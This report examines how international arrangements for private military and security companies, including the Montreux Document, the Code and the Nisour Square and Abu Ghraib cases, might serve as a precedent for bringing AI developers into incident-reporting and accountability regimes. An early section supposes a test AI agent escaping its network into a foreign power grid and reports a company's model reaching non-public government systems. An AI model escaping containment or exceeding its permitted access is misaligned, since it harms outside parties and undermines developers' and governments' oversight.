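# Bringing private AI developers into international confidence-building and accountability regimes: the record of private military and security companies

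## Why promises between states depend on private companies

States make promises to one another about security, such as to announce large military exercises in advance or to spare civilians in war. Private companies often have the people, equipment and information needed to keep these promises. From 2006 on, governments, companies and civil society groups developed international instruments for one such industry, the private military and security companies that guard convoys and embassies in war zones. Since 2020, governments and researchers have tried to bring the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into comparable arrangements, and some treat the security companies as a precedent.

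In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments' texts nearly match. The White House referred to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI), and the Chinese State Council described the same channel as being for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Washington had proposed the idea days earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026).

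Speed is the main reason for such a channel. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Baptista and Chen (2026) wrote that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it.

Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself), and the agent escapes its test network and gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid. The company's engineers may find this in their logs within the hour. Chinese operators see an intrusion from American addresses. The American official who staffs the channel has nothing to send, because nobody has told the government, and the company that could is not a party to the agreement.

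Part of this has already happened, though not between these two countries. In June 2026, a model that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was training and testing in-house got into non-public parts of an Australian government service, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company said it had found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some other recent hacking incidents came to light only when companies reported themselves, as Al-Sayed noted in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?* (2026), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

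EconoTimes reported that by mid-November 2026 neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that week and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government can go a long way towards keeping this second promise by giving orders to its own armed forces, but it cannot keep the promise to warn in the same way because the people who would have to raise the alarm work for private companies.

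### Reducing uncertainty and assigning responsibility

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that reduces uncertainty between states. A state can take such a step alone or agree on it with one or more other states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the concept to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union expanded their channels of communication to make accidental war less likely.

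The term "confidence-building" entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference of 1975, where 35 states agreed to exchange information about their military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them. A state was to give at least 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops, so that a neighbour who saw tanks massing near the border could check whether they were part of an announced exercise.

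Supporters of the AI channel often cite a later example that resembles it more closely. Under a 1987 agreement, Washington and Moscow each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Al-Sayed describes the centers as a secure, round-the-clock line for the messages that arms control agreements call for. In 1988, for instance, the two governments agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date and the launch and impact areas.

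States may carry out these measures selectively, use them to deceive, or drop them when domestic politics change, and there is seldom a way to verify compliance. Puscas adds that this looseness has at times made states more willing to join and comply. Confidence-building measures also do not have to limit what a state builds. The Helsinki states, for example, could hold any manoeuvres they liked, provided they announced them.

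An accountability regime is a set of rules together with the means to find breaches, answer complaints and impose consequences. International humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict is fought and protects people who are not fighting, contains hundreds of rules on matters such as the treatment of prisoners and the choice of targets. These rules become part of an accountability regime only where somebody investigates breaches, such as the killing of a prisoner, and a court or another body can act on the findings.

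Confidence-building measures and accountability regimes therefore serve different purposes. A notice that a manoeuvre will begin on 3 May reduces a neighbour's uncertainty whether or not the troops then behave lawfully. An accountability regime addresses what the troops did by establishing which rule they broke, who is responsible and what that person or state owes. In the power-grid case, a prompt message from Washington that the intrusion was a company's accident might prevent a war, but it would not settle whether the company had been careless or who should pay for the damage.

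Confidence-building and accountability can also conflict. A company that expects its incident report to be used as evidence in a lawsuit has a reason to report late or vaguely. But if reporting carries no consequences, the company has one less reason to prevent the next incident. Al-Sayed worries more about the second danger, that a channel built around states will push corporate accountability aside and hide failures that are clearly the developer's responsibility. She concludes that a channel on the nuclear model is pointless without state regulation of AI companies.

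"Pointless" is probably too strong. Even without regulation, Beijing could use the channel to ask whether an intrusion came from an American laboratory, and Washington could then call the laboratory. But her underlying observation is correct. The nuclear centres worked with information that each government produced about its own missiles. With AI, the government has to get the information from a company first, and American regulation helps little because it only encourages developers to share their models before release.

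### How international law reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, and as a rule it creates no duties for companies based in those states. If the United States has promised to pass on reports of certain incidents and an American developer fails to report one, the developer has not broken that promise, because only the government made it. International law has two main ways of dealing with private conduct that harms another state, and both concern a government's responsibility.

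Attribution is the set of legal rules that decide when a private party's conduct counts as the conduct of a state. The usual statement of these rules is a text that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. Under it, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army and police, and for private bodies that its law has empowered to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's example of such a body is a security firm that runs a prison and so holds powers of detention and discipline. A state is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own.

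Courts require a high degree of control before they attribute a private group's acts to a state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, considered the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua that the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The Court declined to treat their abuses as American acts because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a security guard may well act for the state when he follows a ministry's specific orders, but may not when he loses his temper at a checkpoint. A developer's tests of its own product, run for its own commercial reasons, are still less likely to count as the state's acts, even if the government is one of its customers.

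A state can also be responsible for failing in its own duty to take reasonable steps to prevent certain abuses by others and to punish those who commit them. It can breach this duty even when the abuse itself can't be attributed to it. In 2007 the same Court held that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica, because the Bosnian Serb forces who did the killing were neither organs of Serbia nor under its effective control. But it found that Serbia had violated its duties to prevent the genocide and to punish the perpetrators. A government that does what it reasonably can has complied, even if the abuse happens anyway.

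How much a government has to do depends heavily on what it knows. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. The Court also said that control over a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there. This reasoning fits the escape of an AI agent from a company's laboratory rather well. If the company has told the government, the government's duty to warn is fairly easy to argue. If it has not, a complaining state has to show that the government ought to have known, which is harder. States also still dispute whether a binding duty of this kind applies in cyberspace at all.

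Even where a claim succeeds, the state pays. The company faces consequences only if some other rule reaches it.

### Four routes to a company

Such a rule can reach a company in four ways. The most common is national law. A government accepts an international commitment, then passes a statute or sets licence conditions that companies must follow. Switzerland, for example, requires companies that provide certain security services abroad to report them to the authorities and to join the oversight body for the industry's code of conduct (Buzatu and Siebens, *Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)*, 2024). Where a government is willing to enforce it, law is the strongest of the four routes because it applies even to companies that would rather not take part. But for most purposes a country's law applies only within its borders, and a company may be able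 to move.

A customer's contract can have a similar effect without a new statute. The customer writes the standard into its terms of purchase and can withhold or end the contract if the company falls short. Several governments and the UN buy certain security services only from members in good standing of the same oversight body, and some private clients have written the code into their own contracts. The customer's leverage depends on how much the company needs its business. The contract may also give rights only to the customer, and not to a bystander whom the company's staff have injured.

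A company can also bind itself by a public pledge. In 2010 security companies began to sign an International Code of Conduct (the Code), which sets rules on matters such as the use of force and detention. A pledge can apply across borders more easily than a statute, and companies can agree on one faster than states can agree on a treaty. But a company may decline to sign, or sign and do nothing. More than 700 companies signed the Code before any body existed to check on them, according to Buzatu and Siebens. An association was founded in 2013 to provide this oversight, which governments, companies and civil society groups share. The Code is therefore a multistakeholder instrument, meaning a set of rules that these three groups make or oversee jointly.

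The remaining route is a direct international obligation, which international law places on the company with no national statute in between. Such obligations are rare. The International Criminal Court can try a company's director or guard for a war crime, but it has no jurisdiction over the company. Deep-sea mining is one of the few working examples. A company that wants to explore the international seabed signs a contract with an international authority, and an international chamber can hear disputes between them, but the company still needs a state to sponsor it. States have mostly preferred to regulate companies themselves, and companies have not pressed them to change this.

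In practice the routes overlap. When a government makes membership of the association a condition of its contracts, a company must honour its voluntary pledge to keep working for that government. Buzatu and Siebens call this "coregulation" and credit it with strengthening cross-border oversight. It depends on the customer caring whether companies keep their pledges.

### Security companies and AI developers

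A private military and security company (PMSC) is a business that sells military or security services, whatever it calls itself. These services range from guarding buildings and convoys to running detention sites and training soldiers. One job may involve three governments: the home state where the company is based, the contracting state that hires it and the territorial state where it operates. Each can plausibly expect another to supervise the company. In the non-binding Montreux Document of 2008, states set out what existing law required of each of the three.

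Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, as well as companies in China. Most military suppliers hand over the product, such as a rifle, when they sell it to a government. An AI developer usually continues to run the model on computers it owns or rents, holds the records of what the model did, and employs the few people who understand how it was trained. It may therefore be the first to learn of an incident and the only party able to stop one quickly.

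Private security companies are seen as a precedent because governments faced a similar problem with them and tried several solutions. International law applied mainly to states, but the conduct was private, and a new treaty seemed likely to be slow and to lack the support of the states that mattered most. Governments restated their own duties, companies signed a code of conduct, and statutes and contracts then gave the code some force. There are now well over ten years of records on who joined and what happened to those who broke the rules. Buzatu and Siebens have already proposed this combination as a model for cyberspace, with a code of conduct for companies and outside audits.

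AI developers differ from private security companies in two ways that limit the comparison. A guard who shoots someone at a checkpoint leaves a body and usually witnesses, but an AI agent's intrusion may leave traces that only its developer can read. Governments are also among the security industry's most important customers, which gives them much of their power to regulate it through contracts. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses and the public has less to lose if a ministry ends its contract.

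## Before 2008: security contractors and the gaps in the law

Before 2008, the main treaties on selling military skills abroad dealt with mercenaries. Their drafters were thinking of the foreigners who fought for pay in African wars of the 1960s and 1970s. By the 1990s, companies had entered the business. Executive Outcomes, a South African firm, fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, companies sent tens of thousands of armed employees there. Very few of these employees, if any, met the legal definition of a mercenary.

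### Why an ordinary contractor is not a mercenary

The standard definition is in Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. A person is a mercenary only if all six of these conditions hold:

- somebody recruited the person specially to fight in an armed conflict;
- the person does in fact take a direct part in the hostilities;
- the person's main motive is private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised pay substantially above what its own soldiers of similar rank and function receive;
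- the person holds the nationality of none of the warring parties and does not live in territory that one of them controls;
- the person does not belong to the armed forces of a party;
- no outside state has sent the person on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

In 2004, an American ex-soldier hired by Blackwater, a North Carolina company, to protect diplomats in Baghdad might have earned $500 to $1,500 a day, far more than a sergeant. But the United States was a party to the conflict, so his nationality alone excluded him from the definition of a mercenary, even if he took part in the fighting. Iraqi guards were excluded for the same reason. Guards from Chile or Nepal met the nationality condition, but companies paid them much less, and a prosecutor would have had to show that their pay substantially exceeded an American soldier's. The company could also have argued that it had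 hired them to guard, not to fight.

That last answer is open to dispute. *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan*, a legal analysis that the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress in January 2010, argues that the definition makes no distinction between attack and defence. Men who protect military convoys from insurgents may therefore be taking part in hostilities, and some third-country guards might count as mercenaries. A UN working group came close to the same view in a January 2008 report, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its casebook. The group wrote that most of the third-country guards in Iraq had taken part in a low-intensity conflict, but it also accepted that nobody had specifically recruited them to do so. Since a mercenary must meet all six conditions of the test, those guards did not qualify.

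Article 47 does not make it a crime to be a mercenary, even for a person who meets all six conditions. A mercenary loses the right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war, so a captor can try him for fighting, which it could not do to a soldier. The article also covers only wars between states, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

The UN General Assembly's *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries*, adopted in December 1989, goes further. It criminalises the four activities in its title and a mercenary's own direct participation in hostilities, and it requires its parties to prosecute or extradite suspects. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes that it also applies to civil wars. But its main definition of a mercenary repeats Article 47 almost word for word, except that direct participation becomes part of the offence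 instead of the definition. A second definition covers foreigners recruited to overthrow a government or break up a state, which fits coup plotters but not embassy guards.

The convention needed 22 ratifications and took almost twelve years to get them. The United Nations listed 37 parties in September 2025, only five more than in January 2010. The United States and Britain, where many of the largest companies were based, have not joined, and neither has Iraq. Cuba joined but declared the comparison with soldiers' pay "pointless and irrelevant" and kept its own broader definition.

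In his final report, in December 2003, Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries, wrote that courts trying mercenaries for crimes such as murder had never taken into account that the defendants were mercenaries. He proposed a wider definition of a mercenary that would cover companies' employees, but states did not adopt it.

### Contracting in Iraq and the immunity order

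By then the war in Iraq had created a very large market for contractors. In *Contractors' Support of U.S. Operations in Iraq*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Frisk and Trunkey (2008) estimated that at least 190,000 people were working on American-funded contracts in and around Iraq in early 2008, about one for every member of the US armed forces there. Most of them worked in jobs such as cooking, construction and driving. Some 25,000 to 30,000 people in Iraq worked for private security companies, whose clients were the American and Iraqi governments and other businesses. Between 2003 and 2007 the US government and its contractors spent $6 billion to $10 billion on these companies' services.

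The State Department depended on security contractors more than most customers did. In 2004 it took over from the military the job of protecting the embassy in Iraq, which was becoming its largest, and its own security service had only about 1,500 agents worldwide. It gave Blackwater a one-year contract without competition, partly because the company was already in the country. By May 2008 Blackwater supplied 968 of the 1,400 people working in Iraq under the department's main protection contract, which made it hard for the department to threaten to leave.

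Iraqi courts could do little about these companies. In June 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led occupation administration, issued Order 17, which gave foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi arrest and trial for acts under their contracts. Iraqi courts could act on anything else the contractors did only with written permission from the Authority's head.

The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) issued a revised order on 27 June 2004, the day before the handover to an Iraqi government. In practice, the order let the state that had hired a security company decide whether Iraq could try the company's staff. It gave contractors immunity only for acts "pursuant to the terms and conditions" of a contract, and no contract permits a guard to shoot bystanders. But if the government behind the contract certified that its contractor had acted within those terms, an Iraqi court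 had to accept the certificate as conclusive. Only that government could waive the immunity.

The order left the home state's jurisdiction intact, so much depended on American courts, but most American criminal law does not apply abroad. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 lets federal courts try civilians for serious crimes committed abroad while working with the armed forces. At first it covered only the Defense Department's employees and contractors. After the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, Congress noticed that some of the interrogators there had worked under a contract run by the Interior Department. In October 2004 it extended the act to other agencies' contractors, but only to the extent that their work supported the Defense Department's mission. It was unclear whether a guard who drove diplomats around Baghdad was supporting that mission.

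In 2006, Congress also made contractors subject to military trial, although the Congressional Research Service expected any such trial of a civilian to be challenged as unconstitutional. Frisk and Trunkey observed that, by 2008, courts had hardly tested how any of these laws applied to contractors.

### Nisour Square: thirteen years to a pardon

On 16 September 2007 a Blackwater convoy stopped traffic at Nisour Square, a busy roundabout in Baghdad. Its guards opened fire with machine guns and grenade launchers, killing seventeen Iraqi civilians. Blackwater said its men had come under attack, but Iraqi witnesses said nobody had fired at the convoy. The Iraqi government revoked the company's licence and began negotiating to remove contractors' immunity, which ended in January 2009. The State Department renewed Blackwater's contract in April 2008, before the FBI had finished investigating.

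In December 2008 American prosecutors charged five guards with voluntary manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence, accusing them of killing 14 people and trying to kill 20 more. A sixth guard pleaded guilty. On 31 December 2009 a federal judge dismissed the case against the five, finding that prosecutors had improperly used statements the guards gave State Department investigators soon after the shooting. The guards had to give those statements or risk their jobs, and they had been promised that their words would not be used to prosecute them.

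An appeals court revived the case in 2011. Prosecutors dropped one defendant, rebuilt their evidence and brought about 30 witnesses from Iraq to Washington. In October 2014, seven years after the shooting, a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of first-degree murder and three colleagues of manslaughter and firearms offences. Slatten received a life sentence and the others 30 years each.

On appeal, the guards argued that American courts had no jurisdiction because they had worked for the State Department. The appeals court rejected this in 2017, accepting that the guards had supported the military's mission by protecting diplomats. It still ordered a new trial for Slatten and shorter sentences for the others. Slatten's second trial ended without a verdict. His third ended in December 2018 with another murder conviction, and he later received another life sentence. The other three received new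 sentences of about twelve and a half to fifteen years.

President Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020, more than thirteen years after the shooting. The UN's working group on mercenaries objected that the pardons violated American obligations under international law. But they were valid in American law, and they ended the only prosecution in which the courts had resolved the doubt about jurisdiction against the guards.

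### Abu Ghraib: eighteen years in the civil courts

American soldiers and interrogators tortured and humiliated detainees at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, in late 2003. Photographs of the abuse became public in April 2004. The Virginia company CACI Premier Technology supplied some of the interrogators, and a company called Titan supplied interpreters. Military courts convicted eleven soldiers. Army investigators also implicated contractors, but no prosecutor ever charged an employee of either company over the abuse.

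That left the victims to sue. Titan's corporate successor paid $5.28 million in 2012 to settle the claims of 71 former detainees. CACI did not settle. The case against it, *Al Shimari v. CACI*, began in June 2008 and came to rely on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. CACI argued, among other things, that judges could not review wartime decisions, that it shared the government's immunity and that the statute did not apply to conduct in Iraq. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, the plaintiffs' claims shrank over 16 years and five appeals to conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

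The first jury could not agree on a verdict in the spring of 2024. That November, about 21 years after the abuse, a second jury found CACI liable on both claims and awarded each of three men $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all. CACI had meanwhile filed a claim to make the US government pay any damages.

A federal appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one on 12 March 2026, partly because the United States, not Iraq, had controlled the prison. In June, in a different case, *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the Supreme Court held that courts may not create new claims under the 1789 statute for violations of international norms. It left open only claims that correspond to three offences known to eighteenth-century lawyers: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

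The plaintiffs argued that CACI, like a pirate, had pursued profit through cruelty, without a sovereign's authority and beyond any foreign sovereign's jurisdiction, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit had itself used the phrase "modern-day pirates" in March. But in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), a short opinion of 28 August, the same three judges withdrew their earlier ruling and ordered the dismissal of the case. They did so because the claim on which the jury had ruled no longer existed, not because they found that the jury had got the facts wrong.

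On 30 November 2026 the three men's lawyers announced that they had asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) describes the case as the only one by Abu Ghraib torture victims to reach trial, after more than 25 motions to dismiss it. The center represents the plaintiffs and believes *Cisco* left room for their claims. That looks optimistic, given how little room the Court left. If the petition fails, the men will have litigated for more than 18 years and collected nothing from the verdict.

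### Was there a legal vacuum?

Murder and torture by contractors in Iraq were crimes. Critics of the industry often say that the contractors worked in a "legal vacuum", but this is wrong as a description of the criminal law. Murder was a crime under Iraqi law, which contractors had a general duty to respect even under Order 17. Torture was a crime under American statutes and under international humanitarian law, which binds civilians who commit war crimes as well as soldiers. No prosecution over Nisour Square or Abu Ghraib failed because the conduct was legal.

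The gap in jurisdiction was real, but narrower than the phrase "gaps in the law" suggests. In 2006 a jury in North Carolina convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, of assaulting an Afghan detainee who died in June 2003. Passaro did not work for the Defense Department, but a separate statute covers crimes by Americans on American bases like the one where the assault took place. Prosecutors could probably have tried using the same statute against American contractors at Abu Ghraib, a prison run by the US military, but they never did.

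Evidence was also hard to gather. FBI agents reached Nisour Square weeks after the shooting. Often a company's own staff were the only witnesses American investigators could easily find, and their employer had some power over what they reported. Two former guards of Triple Canopy, another State Department contractor, alleged in a 2006 lawsuit that their supervisor had shot at Iraqi civilians for no reason. The company said it had dismissed the two guards because they had not reported the shootings immediately.

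In other cases the authorities had a suspect in a killing and still did not prosecute. On Christmas Eve 2006 an off-duty Blackwater employee who had been drinking shot dead a bodyguard of Iraq's vice-president inside the fortified zone in central Baghdad. It is hard to see how that could have been an act under his contract. The company flew him home within days, and American prosecutors closed the case in 2010 without charges. It is difficult to tell from outside how much this was due to a lack of proof rather than a lack of will. Lack of proof does not explain the pardons of 2020, because the government had already proved its case.

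The phrase fits civil claims better, especially now compared with 2007. Since *Cisco*, foreigners tortured abroad by American contractors have had almost no prospect of suing under the 1789 statute. Ordinary injury claims remain possible in principle, but in 2009 another federal appeals court rejected such claims against CACI and Titan because their employees had worked as part of a military operation.

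The victims in these two cases needed a government that would investigate quickly and prosecute its own contractors, and a court that could order a company to pay. A new list of prohibited acts would have helped them very little. States addressed the governments' responsibilities in the Montreux Document of September 2008.

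## 2006–2008: the Montreux Document

The Montreux Document grew out of a report on security companies that the Swiss government adopted on 2 December 2005. The government also told its foreign ministry to launch an international initiative on companies working in conflict zones, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Private military and security companies* (2026). The ministry ran the initiative with the ICRC. Government experts met five times, in January and November 2006, November 2007, and April and September 2008. At the last meeting, in the Swiss town of Montreux, 17 states adopted the text by consensus on 17 September 2008, a year and a day after the shooting at Nisour Square.

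### How 17 states agreed

The organisers invited the states most affected by the industry or experienced in dealing with it. These states included the United States, Britain and South Africa as home states, and Iraq, Afghanistan, Angola and Sierra Leone as states where companies had worked. The other ten were Australia, Austria, Canada, China, France, Germany, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine. Several important states in the group had not joined the UN's mercenary convention.

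The organisers also held four meetings with experts from the industry, universities and non-governmental organisations. But neither companies nor civil society groups could join the resulting document, because its main purpose was to recall the responsibilities of states. *The Swiss Initiative comes alive* reported that two trade associations, one of them British, expressed their support anyway. Cockayne (2008), who informally advised the organisers from mid-2006 until the end of the negotiation, described it in *Regulating Private Military and Security Companies*. He thought the text could become a basis for better standards and accountability, though he also discussed its weaknesses.

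In the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), a brochure that prints the text with comments, the two organisers explained that they did not pursue a treaty because it would have taken many years to negotiate and governments held strong, opposing views on the industry. Some governments considered the companies illegitimate, while others could not run their embassies in Iraq without them.

The organisers kept this disagreement out of the document. The text restates law that already binds states, and its preface rules out reading it as creating new obligations, weakening existing ones or endorsing the use of PMSCs. Both governments that want to outlaw the industry and those that depend on it can therefore support the document.

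This made agreement possible within three years, but it also meant that the drafters could not close gaps in existing law. They could only recommend that states do so, and they put those recommendations in a separate part that is not binding.

### What the three kinds of state owe

Part One of the document consists of 27 numbered statements of existing law, most of which deal with the contracting state, the territorial state and the home state. The home state is normally the one where the company is registered, but if the company's principal place of management is in another country, that country is the home state. A company therefore cannot choose which state supervises it simply by registering there.

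A contracting state keeps its own obligations when it hires a company (Statement 1). An occupying power, for instance, must still keep public order even if a company does the guarding. A contracting state may not hand over the few tasks that humanitarian law reserves for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp (Statement 2).

Contracting states must also "ensure respect" for humanitarian law by the companies they hire (Statement 3). Territorial and home states have a similar duty (Statements 9 and 14), and all other states have a more general one (Statement 18). Each state's duty extends only as far as its power. No state may encourage or assist violations, and contracting, territorial and home states must take steps to prevent and suppress them through regulations, discipline or the courts. The contracting state must also make sure that the company's staff know their obligations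 and are trained to meet them, whereas home and territorial states need only spread the text of the Geneva Conventions among companies as widely as possible.

"Within their power" is a sensible limit, since no government can supervise every guard, but it considerably weakens the home state's duty. A home state can change its laws and question a company's directors, but it usually has no officials where the guards work. A government that has never set up a licensing office can argue that it had little power to act, although a critic could answer that it had the power to set one up.

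Human rights law adds a duty to take appropriate measures to prevent, investigate and remedy misconduct by companies "in specific circumstances", which the document does not spell out (Statements 4, 10 and 15). The wording on crime is firmer. Every state must have laws to punish grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, such as the wilful killing of civilians whom the conventions protect. It must search for suspects of any nationality and either try them or hand them over to a state or tribunal that will.

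Statement 7 applies the rules on attribution to security companies. A contract alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. The statement covers the general grounds for attribution, which are governmental authority and state instructions or control. It also covers guards whom the state has incorporated into its armed forces or who belong to a unit under a command responsible to the state. In all these cases the state is responsible for violations and owes reparation to the victims (Statement 8). The organisers' comments describe such cases as exceptions.

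### Companies, guards and managers

Only one of the 27 statements deals with the duties of companies themselves. Under Statement 22, a PMSC must comply with humanitarian law and human rights law to the extent that national law imposes them on it. According to the ICRC's comments, the drafters went no further because humanitarian law binds the parties to a conflict and individuals, and human rights law binds states. A company is none of these, so it has no duty under either body of law unless national law imposes one.

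By contrast, humanitarian law binds a company's employees directly, whatever their legal status, and states can prosecute them for war crimes (Statement 26). Most are civilians, so an enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Statement 25). The comments give guarding a military base against enemy attack as an example of direct participation, so a guard's protection can depend on what he is guarding and against whom.

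Under Statement 27, managers can be criminally liable for international crimes committed by guards under their effective authority and control, if they failed to exercise that control properly. Signing a contract is not enough to make them liable. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known of the crimes, but a civilian manager is liable only if he knew or consciously disregarded information about them, which is harder to prove.

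The difference between the company and its people matters to victims because a court can imprison a guard or a director, but neither is likely to have the money to compensate dozens of families. The company might, but Part One leaves its liability to national law.

### Good practices with consequences

Part Two lists 73 good practices, of which 23 are for contracting states, 29 for territorial states and 21 for home states. States have no legal duty to follow them. But once a government writes one into a contract or a licence, the company has to comply or risk losing the business. The table shows the means available to each type of state, with practice numbers in brackets.

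| State | Instrument | Terms it can set | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | The contract | Clean record, training, lawful weapons, complaint procedures, reparation for victims (5–14); financial security for performance (17) | Termination, financial penalties, exclusion from later contracts, removal of individual guards (20) |
| Territorial | A time-limited or job-specific operating licence (25) | Similar conditions (30–40), a bond (41), limits on staff numbers and weapons (42, 44) | Suspension or loss of the licence, loss of the bond, fines, a ban on reapplying (48) |
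| Home | A licence to provide services abroad (54) | Similar conditions (60–67) | Suspension or loss of the licence, a ban on reapplying, civil and criminal penalties (69) |

The practices for customers are the most detailed. Before signing, a ministry should look into the company's past work, ownership and references (2), and it should consider selecting on more than the lowest price (5). Good practice 14 suggests putting the selection criteria into the contract, so a company that trained its guards when it bid must keep training them. Good practice 15 extends the standards to subcontractors. Guards who use their weapons should report it at once (18).

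To check that companies keep to their contracts, good practice 21 calls for monitoring bodies with enough resources and "independent audit and investigation capacity". It also recommends that the customer keep officials on site with authority to oversee the work, and that it be able to veto or remove particular guards. At Nisour Square, by contrast, much of the early evidence consisted of statements the guards gave to their own customer.

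All this assumes that the customer can use its powers without losing a service it needs. A threat to terminate the contract is credible only if another company can take over. The State Department depended on Blackwater in Iraq, so it could hardly make that threat. Financial penalties suit such a customer better because it can impose them and keep the guards.

The drafters used weaker wording for home states than for territorial states. A territorial state's good practice is "to require" a licence, but a home state's is only "to consider establishing" a licensing system. Home states are also only to consider corporate criminal liability and jurisdiction over serious crimes committed abroad. Yet a territorial state at war may have lost control of parts of its country, so the home state may be the only one of the two with working courts.

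### A shooting on the road in state C

Suppose state B's foreign ministry hires a firm based in state A to escort convoys in state C, where there is a war. A guard fires on a car that comes too close, and two civilians die.

If the guard meant to kill civilians, he has probably committed a war crime. A, B and C must all investigate and, where international law requires it, prosecute him or hand him over. If he panicked, there may be no international crime, and the case falls under ordinary criminal law. C's courts would normally have jurisdiction. But B may have obtained immunity for its contractors, as the United States did in Iraq, and the courts of A and B can try him only if their criminal law covers what he did in C. Under the document's good practices 22 and 51, governments negotiating immunity with each other should watch for the risk that no court can try such a case. The organisers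 added in their comments that at least one of the states should always be able to exercise jurisdiction.

B owes the families reparation only if the shooting counts as its own act. B gave no order to fire, and escorting a convoy is not obviously a governmental function. B is still responsible for its own failures, for example if it never made sure the guards knew the rules or suppressed an investigation. Tougas (2015), in *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document*, recalls a 1925 arbitration over the murder of an American named Janes in Mexico. Nobody argued that Mexico could have prevented the murder, but the commission held Mexico liable because it had not diligently prosecuted the killer.

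C must do what it can to make the company respect the law on its territory, but it might not control the road. A must also do what it can, and it can act against the company's directors and registration. But A might not know about the shooting unless it has required the company to report such incidents or has agreed with B and C to share information.

The firm owes whatever the national law of A, B or C requires. If one of these states lets the families sue the firm, they may recover some compensation. If none does, they have to rely on B's human rights duty to provide a remedy. As Tougas notes, the United States and Israel deny that certain human rights treaties apply to a state's conduct outside its territory. If B takes the same view, nobody accepts a duty to pay the families.

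Two of the good practices could still help them. B could require the company by contract to compensate people its staff wrongfully harm (14). C could demand a bond before it lets the company work (41), although that practice does not provide for giving the forfeited money to the victims. B and C would have to take these steps before the shooting, when B wants its convoys protected quickly and C may need B's support in the war.

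### Who joined

A state joins by sending a letter or diplomatic note to the Swiss foreign ministry. By December 2014 the number of states had grown from the original 17 to 51, and the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had also joined, according to the Swiss government's *Private military and security companies* (2014). Growth then slowed. The latest count in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document* is 61 states, just under a third of the UN's members, and three organisations.

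Most of the participating states are European. *The Montreux Document*, by DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises governments on the oversight of armies, police and private security, lists 56 participants as of 1 June 2020. Of these, 38 were in the UN's Western and Eastern European groups, though the Western group also includes countries such as the United States and Australia. Africa had five participants, as did Latin America and the Caribbean. Russia, Israel, Turkey, India and the United Arab Emirates were not on the list. Five states have joined since then, so some of these gaps may have closed, but Russia is very unlikely to have joined.

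Russia's absence has mattered most. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian companies Wagner and Redut tortured and executed prisoners of war and civilians, according to a 2024 text of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. Although private military companies are illegal under Russian law, the assembly considered Russia fully responsible for the two companies' acts because of its links with them and its financial and operational support.

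Joining the document would not have changed this legal position, because the text only restates obligations that states have whether or not they join. By staying out, Russia avoided publicly acknowledging that these rules apply to its companies, and avoided the discussions with other governments that follow from that acknowledgement.

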